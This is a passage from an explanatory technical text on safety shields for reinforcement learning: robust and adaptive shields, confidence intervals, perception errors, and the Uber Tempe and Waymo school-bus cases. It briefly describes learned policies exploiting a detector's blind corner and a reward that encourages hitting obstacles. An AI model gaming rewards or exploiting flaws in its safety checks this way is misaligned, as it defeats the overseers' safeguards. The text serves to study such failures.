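The most direct test for shortcuts is to label the concepts in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's concepts. When no labels are available, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks until they all answer accurately and then comparing their concepts. If the concepts differ, the task probably allows shortcuts, but matching concepts don't rule shortcuts out, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

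Labelling the concepts during training can help prevent shortcuts, but ruling them all out may require labels for every combination of concepts. Even a few labels can help a great deal. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used one labelled image per concept, plus altered copies of it. In one task, the network saw pairs of handwritten digits and was given only the sum of each pair. From the sums alone, it could have learned to call every pair that adds up to 10 "8 and 2". The labelled images show what each digit looks like, so training can favour the answer that adds up to 10 and whose labelled images resemble the handwritten digits.

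Over ten runs, this raised digit accuracy to 96%, from 27% with an earlier method that had no labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards labelled only "valid" or "invalid", accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. An older method that combined labelled examples with a semantic loss did about as well, so most of the improvement probably came from the examples.

Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a network can get the sums of digits right while misreading the digits, but it cannot get both the sums and the products right without reading the digits correctly. Some second tasks still leave a shortcut, such as asking which digit is larger instead of asking for the product.

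Adding a rule can also help. If a rule prohibits a light from being red and green at once, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will violate that rule when a pedestrian appears beside a green light. This works only if the training data contains such scenes.

Some methods, such as requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, need no extra labels. Reconstruction can stop the network from assigning two different digits to the same concept, but not from consistently swapping two concepts, because it can learn to reconstruct a pedestrian whenever it outputs "red light".

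Labelled examples prevent such swaps, but the method assumes that the network represents images of the same concept similarly. That assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, but Marconato and colleagues warn that good examples are harder to find when concepts are entangled or have no clear visual form.

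## Guarantees when the transition model is learned

Classical and probabilistic shields assume a given model of the environment, but few real machines come with one. The builders of a delivery robot may know that it can slip on a wet ramp but not how often, so they have to estimate the probability from trials. The estimate will have some error, and the shield's guarantee depends on how the shield's calculations handle it.

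### Why a single best estimate is not enough

The obvious way to estimate a transition probability is to use the observed frequency. If the robot fell off the ramp in 3 of 100 trials, the model sets the probability of a fall at 3%, and the shield calculates risk as though that figure were exact.

Suppose the true probability of a fall is 5% and the team runs only ten trials. The robot completes all ten without a fall about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. In that case, the learned model contains no falls, so even a classical shield lets the robot use the ramp.

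Estimating many actions at once makes the problem worse, because the shield allows those whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 20 actions each carry a 20% risk of a fall, and the shield allows any action with an estimated risk of at most 10%. Each action has about a 38% chance of causing at most one fall in ten trials, so on average the shield allows seven or eight of the 20. Training then steers the policy towards whichever of these earns the most reward. Overestimates do not cancel this out, because they only make the shield block actions it could have allowed.

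### Intervals and a worst-case opponent

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval. The method samples each action many times in each state, counts the resulting states, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. The interval contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ, where the user chooses the error τ.

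If a fall never happens in N samples, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

For τ = 0.001, this gives:

| Samples without a fall | Upper limit for one step | Upper limit over 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.073 | almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0076 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 0.0004 | 0.037 |

The last column shows why these shields need so much data. Even after 1,000 samples without a fall, the data cannot rule out that a robot taking 100 such steps per run would fall in more than half of its runs.

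The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. With 50 uncertain transitions and an error probability τ of 0.001 each, that sum is 0.05, so all 50 intervals are right with at least 95% confidence. Larger models need a smaller τ, but this widens the intervals only slowly. For example, a grid of 225 cells with five actions has 253,125 conceivable transitions, and keeping 95% confidence across all of them raises the upper limit after 1,000 samples from 0.0076 to about 0.016.

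An MDP with sets of possible probabilities is called a robust MDP. To calculate risks in it, the shield imagines an adversary who picks the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose crossing the ramp can end on the far side, on a ledge or in a fall, with these intervals:

| Result of crossing | Risk of a fall from there | Interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side | 0% | 75–95% | 75% |
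| Ledge | 30% | 5–20% | 18% |
| Fall | 100% | 0–7% | 7% |

The adversary first gives each result its lower limit, which uses up 80% of the probability. It puts as much of the remaining 20% as it can on the fall, which takes 7%, and the other 13% on the ledge, which brings the ledge to 18%. The worst-case risk is 0.07 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 12.4%. A model with single estimates of 90%, 10% and 0% would put the risk at 3%. As long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the true risk cannot exceed 12.4%.

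Repeating this calculation backwards from the violations gives each state a minimum, the lowest risk that any behaviour can ensure against the adversary.

### The violation budget

When a shield checks each step separately, the total risk over a run can exceed the shield's threshold. In the earlier three-step example, a 20% threshold allowed a total risk of 27.1%. The robust shield prevents this by carrying a violation budget from step to step.

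The budget starts at the risk limit for the whole run. Before each move, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least that state's minimum, which is 100% if the rule is already broken. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the adversary's probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

In the three-step example, the budget starts at 20%. If the agent takes the optional risk at the first step, disaster follows with probability 10%. The budget for the remaining 90% of cases is then at most x, where 0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, so x ≈ 11.1%. The shield blocks a second optional risk because, combined with the unavoidable 10% risk at the last step, it would bring the risk from that point on to 19%. With the second risk blocked, the total risk over all three steps is 19%.

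On the ramp, a robot with a 20% budget could cross and assign budgets of 10% to the far side and 30% to the ledge. The average under the adversary's probabilities is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.30 + 0.07 = 19.9%, which is within the 20% budget.

The team proved that on the robust MDP this shield allows only safe policies and, if the minimums are exact, the agent can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can guarantee a risk limit without interfering with some compliant policies, because the shields they studied use only the agent's past choices, while here the agent has to divide its budget in advance. In their coin-toss example, with a 50% limit, the agent can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right one before the toss, and may then press the bad button only in the left room.

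The agent therefore has to learn how to divide budgets as well as how to act. The team's software simplifies this with a heuristic that raises every next state's minimum by the same margin. Both rooms would get 50%, and the agent could not press the bad button with certainty in either, so the software allows less freedom than the theorem describes.

### What the theorem promises

The central theorem guarantees that every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit in the real environment, both during and after training, if the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals. The intervals contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence.

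The guarantee involves two probabilities. Suppose a robot must avoid collisions in at least 95% of its runs, and the shield ensures this with 95% confidence. If many teams each collected their own samples and built their own shield, at least 95% of the shields would keep to the limit. The theorem doesn't limit how often robots using the other shields collide. For a single robot with a newly built shield, the overall chance of a collision in a run is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. A faulty shield also stays faulty, so a company that installed it in a thousand robots would have the same fault in all of them.

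Another theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses by using the shield, compared with the best safe policy. This loss shrinks as the intervals narrow, because the shield then blocks fewer actions unnecessarily.

### How the shields performed

The experiments used three environments in two variants each:

| Environment | Rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times | 0.5 |
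| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After stepping on a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

The medic rule is a duty triggered by an accident, and its finite deadline lets the shield treat it as a safety property.

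The experiments compared four shields, one built from the true transition probabilities, one from single estimates of them, and two from intervals. One of the interval shields was also given the set of possible transitions, which the other inferred from the data. The learned shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the interval shields had an overall confidence of 95%.

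With small and moderate samples, the single-estimate shield frequently fell short of the required safety probability, often while earning high rewards, as in Pac-Man. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever the team could build them. With little data, they earned less reward and stayed well above the required safety level. As the samples grew, their results came close to those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

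With too little data, an interval shield sometimes could not be built. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no behaviour could meet even the 50% requirement against the adversary. This failure is useful because the team learns that the data are insufficient before the agent moves, whereas a single-estimate shield built from the same data gives no warning.

The safety measurements are rough. Each used 15 episodes, and the results are averaged over three random seeds. A policy that broke the medic rule in 3% of its episodes, three times the permitted rate, would complete 45 episodes without a violation about a quarter of the time. The experiments can reveal a badly unsafe shield, but they include too few episodes to support a figure like 99%, which only the proof can do.

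### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs a finite model. Full Pac-Man has far too many states, since each of the 28 free cells may or may not hold a coin. The abstraction ignores the coins and keeps the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which leaves 4,624 states. This works because coins have no effect on the ghost. If an abstraction merged dry and wet tiles, its intervals would describe a mixture of the two, and the shield could underestimate the risk on wet tiles. The labelling also has to be correct, since the samples only measure how often the robot reaches states that the model labels as violations.

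Sampling is a greater obstacle. The method needs data on every action in every state, including steering towards the edge of the ramp. On the grid of 225 cells, taking 20,000 samples per state and action requires 22.5 million samples in total. The team collected them from a simulator that can start in any state. Collecting them with a real robot would mean driving it to the edge thousands of times without a shield. If engineers use a simulator instead, the guarantee applies to the simulator, and they need another reason to believe the real ramp behaves the same way.

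Samples alone also cannot prove that something never happens. The user must therefore either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Suppose an action has led to the same state in every sample. With τ = 0.001, it takes about 760 samples to rule out another result with a probability of at least 1%, and about 7,600 to rule out one with a probability of at least 0.1%. A hazard rarer than the assumed minimum can be missing from the model.

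Finally, the guarantee holds only if the environment does not change. If the ramp wears smooth after the trials, the intervals describe the old surface. Collecting more data before the change would only have narrowed them around the wrong value.

### Learning from existing records

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a method that builds a shield from a fixed dataset, such as the records many organisations already have of a machine in operation. The method then trains a policy on the same data, so no exploration is needed. It assumes that the user knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Actions that are rare in the data get wide intervals for their transition probabilities, and the shield tends to block them.

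The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper–Pearson method but much less precise for rare events. With 1,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's upper limit is about 0.062 above the estimate. With the same settings, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for an event that never occurred is 0.0076.

The guarantee is also weaker. Each allowed action leaves the agent able to keep its later risk within the threshold, but only with a set level of confidence, which was 90% in the experiments. The shield does not count risks already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed the threshold. The proof assumes that every state has at least one action that is safe enough. In states without one, the software allows the least risky action and any others close to it in risk.

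Galesloot and colleagues repeated each of their experiments 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small datasets. On the largest benchmark, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average score of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The experiments measured safety only indirectly, through scores. A negative score proves that a policy can reach an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive score may still do so occasionally if its rewards outweigh the penalties.

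### Updating the shield during training

The adaptive shield that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues published in August 2026 starts with no data. It re-estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience, by default every 1,000 episodes. The user again has to know which transitions are possible.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action at 5% of steps, whether or not the shield allows it. When they limited these random actions to permitted ones, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Because random actions can bypass the shield, the guarantee does not hold during training. About 64% of 20-step episodes include at least one random action.

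Of the three methods compared for estimating the probabilities, only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality has a statistical guarantee. Its 90% confidence applies to a single model, so it does not cover a series of ten updated ones. The default method produces narrower intervals but has no guarantee.

With the default settings and a risk threshold of 5%, the final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of episodes in four environments. Policies trained without a shield were unsafe far more often in two of these, at 40.1% on a choice between two roads and 99.2% on a flight close to a gravity well. The shield reduced reward considerably near the gravity well, where the policy scored about 8, compared with 20 for a shield that had the true probabilities.

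In the fifth environment, an aircraft has to avoid another plane, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane moves at random, so the estimates improved slowly, and the shield could usually do no more than select the least risky action. Worst-case reasoning also favoured familiar routes, because frequently visited states have narrow intervals and so look safer than unexplored states that may be better. Updating more often, every 250 episodes, raised the unsafe share to 12.9%.

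The length of the lookahead mattered as much as the estimates. When the agent had to choose between two roads, each 100 steps long, shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the dangerous road, while those that looked ahead at least 100 steps did not.

### Keeping a way back to safety

Recovery-based shields check whether a backup policy could still bring the agent to safety after the proposed action. If so, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The engineer only has to certify the backup policy, which can be much simpler than the learned one.

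Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply this to machines with continuous movement, which have no finite list of states. A Gaussian process predicts both where the machine will go and how uncertain that prediction is, with more uncertainty where data is scarce. For each proposed action, the shield does the following:

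1. It predicts the result of the action, followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup controller.
2. It draws a region around each predicted position that should contain the true one with very high probability.
3. It allows the action only if every region lies within the safe area and the last one lies within a smaller area that the backup controller can never leave.

The risks permitted at each step add up to the limit for the whole run. With a risk of at most 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. The shield calculates the regions with formulas because simulation would be too slow for risks this small. Confirming with 99% confidence that a risk is at most 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 simulated runs without a violation, and the shield would have to repeat this at every decision.

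The theorem requires smooth dynamics and a backup controller whose safe area is known from the start. It also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the predicted positions are close to normally distributed. The uncertainty estimates are least reliable at the start, and some violations occurred early in training. By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test run on all ten tasks.

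That result is weak evidence about learning on one of these tasks, in which a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earns points for staying upright and moving forward. The shield overrode the policy at every step because the area the backup controller could certify was too small to allow any hopping. The backup controller therefore chose every action, and the robot scored 1,000, exactly the reward for staying upright throughout.

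In *RECREG* (2026), the same two researchers remove the need for a ready-made backup by training one alongside the main policy. The backup learns only to avoid violations. When the shield rejects an action, the main policy's estimate for that action moves towards zero, so the policy learns to stop proposing it.

If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the agent has to estimate them, it holds once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The sufficient number of visits grows in proportion to

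(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which the shield must detect danger, ε is slightly below the risk allowed per step, δ is the permitted error, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Take a grid of 225 cells with five actions, a lookahead of 20 steps, an error of 1%, and a 5% risk spread over 100 steps. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives about four trillion visits to each state and action. A third version estimates the risks directly, without a transition model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

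In practice the method did much better than these bounds suggest. Over the final 100 training episodes, both versions without a known model reached the required safety level in almost all the small environments and fell short mainly in the larger ones.

In a separate comparison with known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than an earlier shield that divides its violation budget among the next states. On a grid with bombs, for example, RECREG earned 26.3 and the earlier shield 19.0. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the larger set of choices that the earlier shield's agent has to learn.

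### Shields inside neural world models

None of these calculations works directly on camera images, which have too many states to enumerate. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced latent shielding, in which a neural network learns a compressed model of the environment and the shield simulates possible futures inside it. The simulations covered only about 15 steps because the network's errors accumulate.

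*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends this approach and gives conditions under which it can be trusted. The shield simulates the policy many times from the current state and hands control to a backup policy if too many simulations end in a violation. It uses a learned estimate of the risk after the simulations stop.

Estimating the risk over n steps to within ε requires the world model's error for a single step to be at most ε/n in every state. For 20 steps and an accuracy of 5 percentage points, the limit is 0.25 percentage points per step. About 2,950 simulations are then enough for 95% confidence. Running the simulations is feasible, but nobody can check a neural network's error in every state of a video game. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding, but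 suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

RECREG also has a neural version, which likewise depends on an accurate world model. In *Seaquest*, one of its rules obliged the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The neural version earned more reward than the earlier neural shield and kept violations low.

The methods differ in what they promise and in when the promise begins:

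| Method | Source of the model | Promise | Protection during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Samples of every state and action | Risk limit for the whole run, with stated confidence | From the first step |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Existing records | Risk limit from each state onwards, with stated confidence | Not needed, as the agent does not explore |
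| Brorholt and colleagues | The agent's experience | None for the whole run | Partial, as random actions bypass the shield |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian processes | The agent's experience, plus a backup controller | Risk limit for the whole run, if the model's uncertainty is accurate | Unreliable at first |
| RECREG, estimated probabilities | The agent's experience | Risk limit for the whole run, after enough visits | Unreliable at first |
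| Neural world models | Images from the agent's experience | Accurate risk estimates, if the model is accurate | Unreliable at first |

The neural shields also have to predict whether each imagined state breaks a rule. The agent receives correct labels only for the states it visits, so the shield can miss a violation in an imagined state even when the world model predicts the movement correctly.

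## Guarantees when the facts come from learned perception

The shields with learned transition models still received correct facts about the agent's current state. A machine that relies on cameras usually gets these facts from a neural network, which is sometimes wrong. Critics of ethical governors raised this problem for weapons, but it affects every rule layer.

Suppose a car must stop at a junction if the light is red, but the network fails to detect the light. The theorem prover finds no applicable rule against entering and derives that the car may enter. The car runs the red light even though every step of the proof is valid.

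The wording of a rule affects which perception errors are dangerous. If the car may enter an intersection only when the light is green, it stops when the network fails to detect the light, but it still goes if the network classifies red as green. Exceptions add another risk. If a police officer can wave cars through a red light, a network that detects an officer who isn't there cancels the prohibition.

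### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector misses the forbidding fact in one of every 1,000 decisions where that fact holds, and each error is independent of the others. The probability of at least one miss in n such decisions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The probability of at least one miss is about 9.5% over 100 decisions, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in less than two minutes. To keep the probability of a miss over 1,000 decisions down to 1%, the detector could miss only about one fact in 100,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tests without an error.

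In practice, errors are seldom independent. If low sun hides a red light in one camera frame, it will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the 1,000 decisions consist of ten frames at each of 100 red lights, and the network misses one light in 1,000, each time in all ten frames. The average error rate is unchanged, and the probability of at least one miss falls to 9.5%, but each miss now lasts for the whole approach, so the car runs the light. If errors were independent, the chance of missing a light in all ten frames would be 1 in 10³⁰. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore consider the danger negligible, even though the car runs one red light in 1,000.

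Cars that run the same network also share its errors, including any reasoning shortcuts.

The error rate also depends on where the policy goes. Suppose a detector for Pac-Man always misses scared ghosts in one corner of the maze and never misses them elsewhere. If one in 1,000 test images shows a scared ghost in that corner, the measured error rate is 0.1%. But the corner is the only place where the rule layer lets Pac-Man score by eating ghosts. Because training reinforces whatever earns points, a policy trained with this layer can learn to wait for ghosts there without any information about the detector's flaw. If a fifth of its encounters with scared ghosts then happen in the corner, the error rate is 20%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

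### Assuming a good enough detector

One way to keep the proof is to assume a limit on the detector's error and build that limit into the rules. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, did this for policies that learn from images. Their system works as follows:

1. Before the policy starts training, an object detector learns to locate the objects that matter for safety. The team made its training images by pasting a picture of each object onto a background at different positions and angles.
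2. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X proves that a simple model of the agent's behaviour is safe, given equations for how things move. The team turns this proof into a monitor that classifies actions as safe or unsafe.
3. When the policy proposes an action, the detector supplies the positions and the monitor checks the action. If it is unsafe, the system picks a safe action at random.

In their simplest example, an agent approaches a fixed obstacle. It moves at speed v, measures its distance from the obstacle as d, and can brake at rate B. It may apply acceleration a for the next T seconds only if

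d − ε > (vT + aT²/2) + (v + aT)²/2B

The first term on the right is the distance it will cover in those T seconds, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. The monitor subtracts ε from the measured distance to allow for detector error. At a steady 10 metres per second, with T = 1 second and B = 5 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 10 + 10 = 20 metres. If ε is 1 metre, the measured distance must be more than 21 metres.

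Hunt and colleagues proved that the agent stays safe throughout training under four assumptions. The detector must place every relevant object within a fixed distance of its true position. The agent must start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. The models of the environment and the agent's behaviour must both cover everything that can happen.

They compared the system with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple simulations. The figures are medians of at least four runs:

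| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's, avoid O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes past obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can clean up for points. The monitor prevented the unsafe behaviour that this reward encourages.

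These results show that a proved monitor can work with a learned detector when the images are simple. The assumption about the detector is much harder to meet on a real road, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". The allowance ε covers small errors in an obstacle's position, but not an obstacle that the detector misses. The assumption must also hold for every relevant object in every image, and testing can only estimate how often it fails.

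### Acting on a set of possible states

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed limit with a measured one. The network outputs a set of possible states, and this set contains the true state with a stated probability, called its coverage. For 95% coverage, the standard method has four steps:

1. Engineers set aside labelled images that the network has not trained on.
2. They record the probability that the network gives to the true state in each image.
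3. They choose a cut-off that slightly more than 95% of these probabilities reach.
4. For each new image, the set includes every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.1, and the network gives "clear road" a probability of 0.7, "pedestrian ahead" 0.25 and "cyclist ahead" 0.05. The set then contains "clear road" and "pedestrian ahead". The rule layer allows only actions permitted in both states, so the car has to brake.

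Coverage is an average over all situations. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, 95% coverage overall could mean 99% by day and 59% at night. The method also requires new images to be exchangeable with the ones set aside, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations. A rule layer can break this condition, because blocking actions changes where the machine goes and what its camera records.

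Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested such a shield on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network used camera images to classify the robot's position and heading into one of 15 states. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the sets larger, so the robot was more likely to get stuck because no single action was permitted in all the states in the set. The robot completed its runs more often with 95% coverage than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best guess, but less often with higher coverage.

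Scarbro and colleagues say their shield provides safety guarantees at run time, but they prove this only for agents with perfect perception. They leave a proof for camera-based agents to future work because their calibration data do not match what the shielded agent encounters. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating, and repeating. Each round would change the shield and therefore the agent's behaviour again, and they have not tested whether the process converges.

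### Measuring errors separately for each state

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating how often the network makes each error in each true state. How often it misclassifies a red light as green does not depend on how many red lights the policy drives towards. In the Pac-Man example, this method would reveal the 100% error rate in the corner if the model treats that corner as a separate state.

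The method puts a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval around each error rate, as robust shields do for transitions. It assumes that the transition model is exactly right.

The shield keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and every output from the network. Because the error rates are intervals, the shield must keep a range of beliefs. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is permitted is at least β under every belief in that range.

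Scarbro and Mangal give a numerical example, which works like this for a traffic light. The probability that the light is green is between 40% and 60%. The network outputs "green" for 70–90% of green lights and for 20–40% of red ones. It now outputs "green", so the lowest possible probability that the light is green is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The highest value is about 0.87, using the opposite ends of the ranges. If the car may drive only on green, the shield lets it drive when β is 0.5 but not when β is 0.6.

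If all the error rates lie within their intervals, a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is a lower bound on the probability that a permitted action keeps the agent safe for one step. Even if γ is 1 and β is 0.999, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. The remaining 63% matches the figure for the detector that misses one fact in 1,000. With γ still at 1 and β at 0.95, the highest value in the experiments, the guarantee over 20 steps is 36%. Actual safety can be much better than this because the bound uses the worst case at every step.

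The model also assumes that the network's output depends only on the current state. A smear on the lens violates this, because a misreading in one frame is then likely to recur in the next. Fog can push the error rates outside the intervals.

The experiments included a version of the taxiway task, with 200 runs of up to 20 steps for each setting. The table shows each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures. The last two rows use the perception data from the conformal study, so they can be compared only with each other.

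| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Belief from single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Belief from intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Belief from intervals, conformal study's data | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield had fewer failures mainly because it stopped most runs. An older shield was even stricter. It allows only actions that are safe in every state the outputs have not ruled out, so it treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with 49%. It blocked almost every run at the first step.

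Better perception reduces this drawback. In a pole-balancing task where the network's output nearly always identified the state, 97–99% of runs finished safely with each usable shield, and none got stuck. The interval shield was too slow to use on that task, which had 82 states, or on another with 344.

Getting stuck can be dangerous, for example if a car stops on a railway crossing. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck machine could take another reading, halt, or alert a human operator. But another reading may repeat the error, and the operator can also be wrong.

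### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published a timeline of how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
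|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

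The software tracked her from 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its rules for predicting movement depended on the classification. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

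Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

Another rule made the software suppress braking for one second when avoiding a collision required harder braking than it normally allowed. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

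The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, not perception. The operator was looking at a phone streaming a television show. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and oversight of operators, and found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of limitations such as the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

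Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when this can only soften a collision. It also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with that system on avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

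### Rule checks in current automated driving

Self-driving companies now combine learned planners with separate checks. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) describes how the trucking company Aurora encodes firm traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants" that its system must always obey. Within those limits, the system learns from expert drivers. Aurora calls its design "Proposer-Ranker" because it proposes a broad set of behaviours and then ranks them.

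The robotaxi company Waymo uses a learned model to generate the car's path and a separate onboard layer to verify it, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). But the learned model also identifies the objects around the car and produces signals for the verification. The check therefore still depends on learned perception, and an object that the model misses could be missing from both the planning and the check. Neither company gives error rates for its checks in these descriptions.

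### Waymo and the school buses

Official records describe Waymo cars breaking the clear duty to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

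Waymo explained one cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, but then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

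This behaviour resulted from a prediction about another vehicle, combined with the wrong priority between two duties. Waymo does not attribute it to a failure to see the bus or its signals. The update that Waymo finished installing on 17 November 2025 stopped the software from putting the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped. In defeasible deontic logic, this would be a change to the superiority relation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

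Another incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped and requested help, as Scarbro and colleagues suggest for a stuck machine, but the answer it received was wrong. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

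In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the software update was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault, and NHTSA has not yet established whether the update was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

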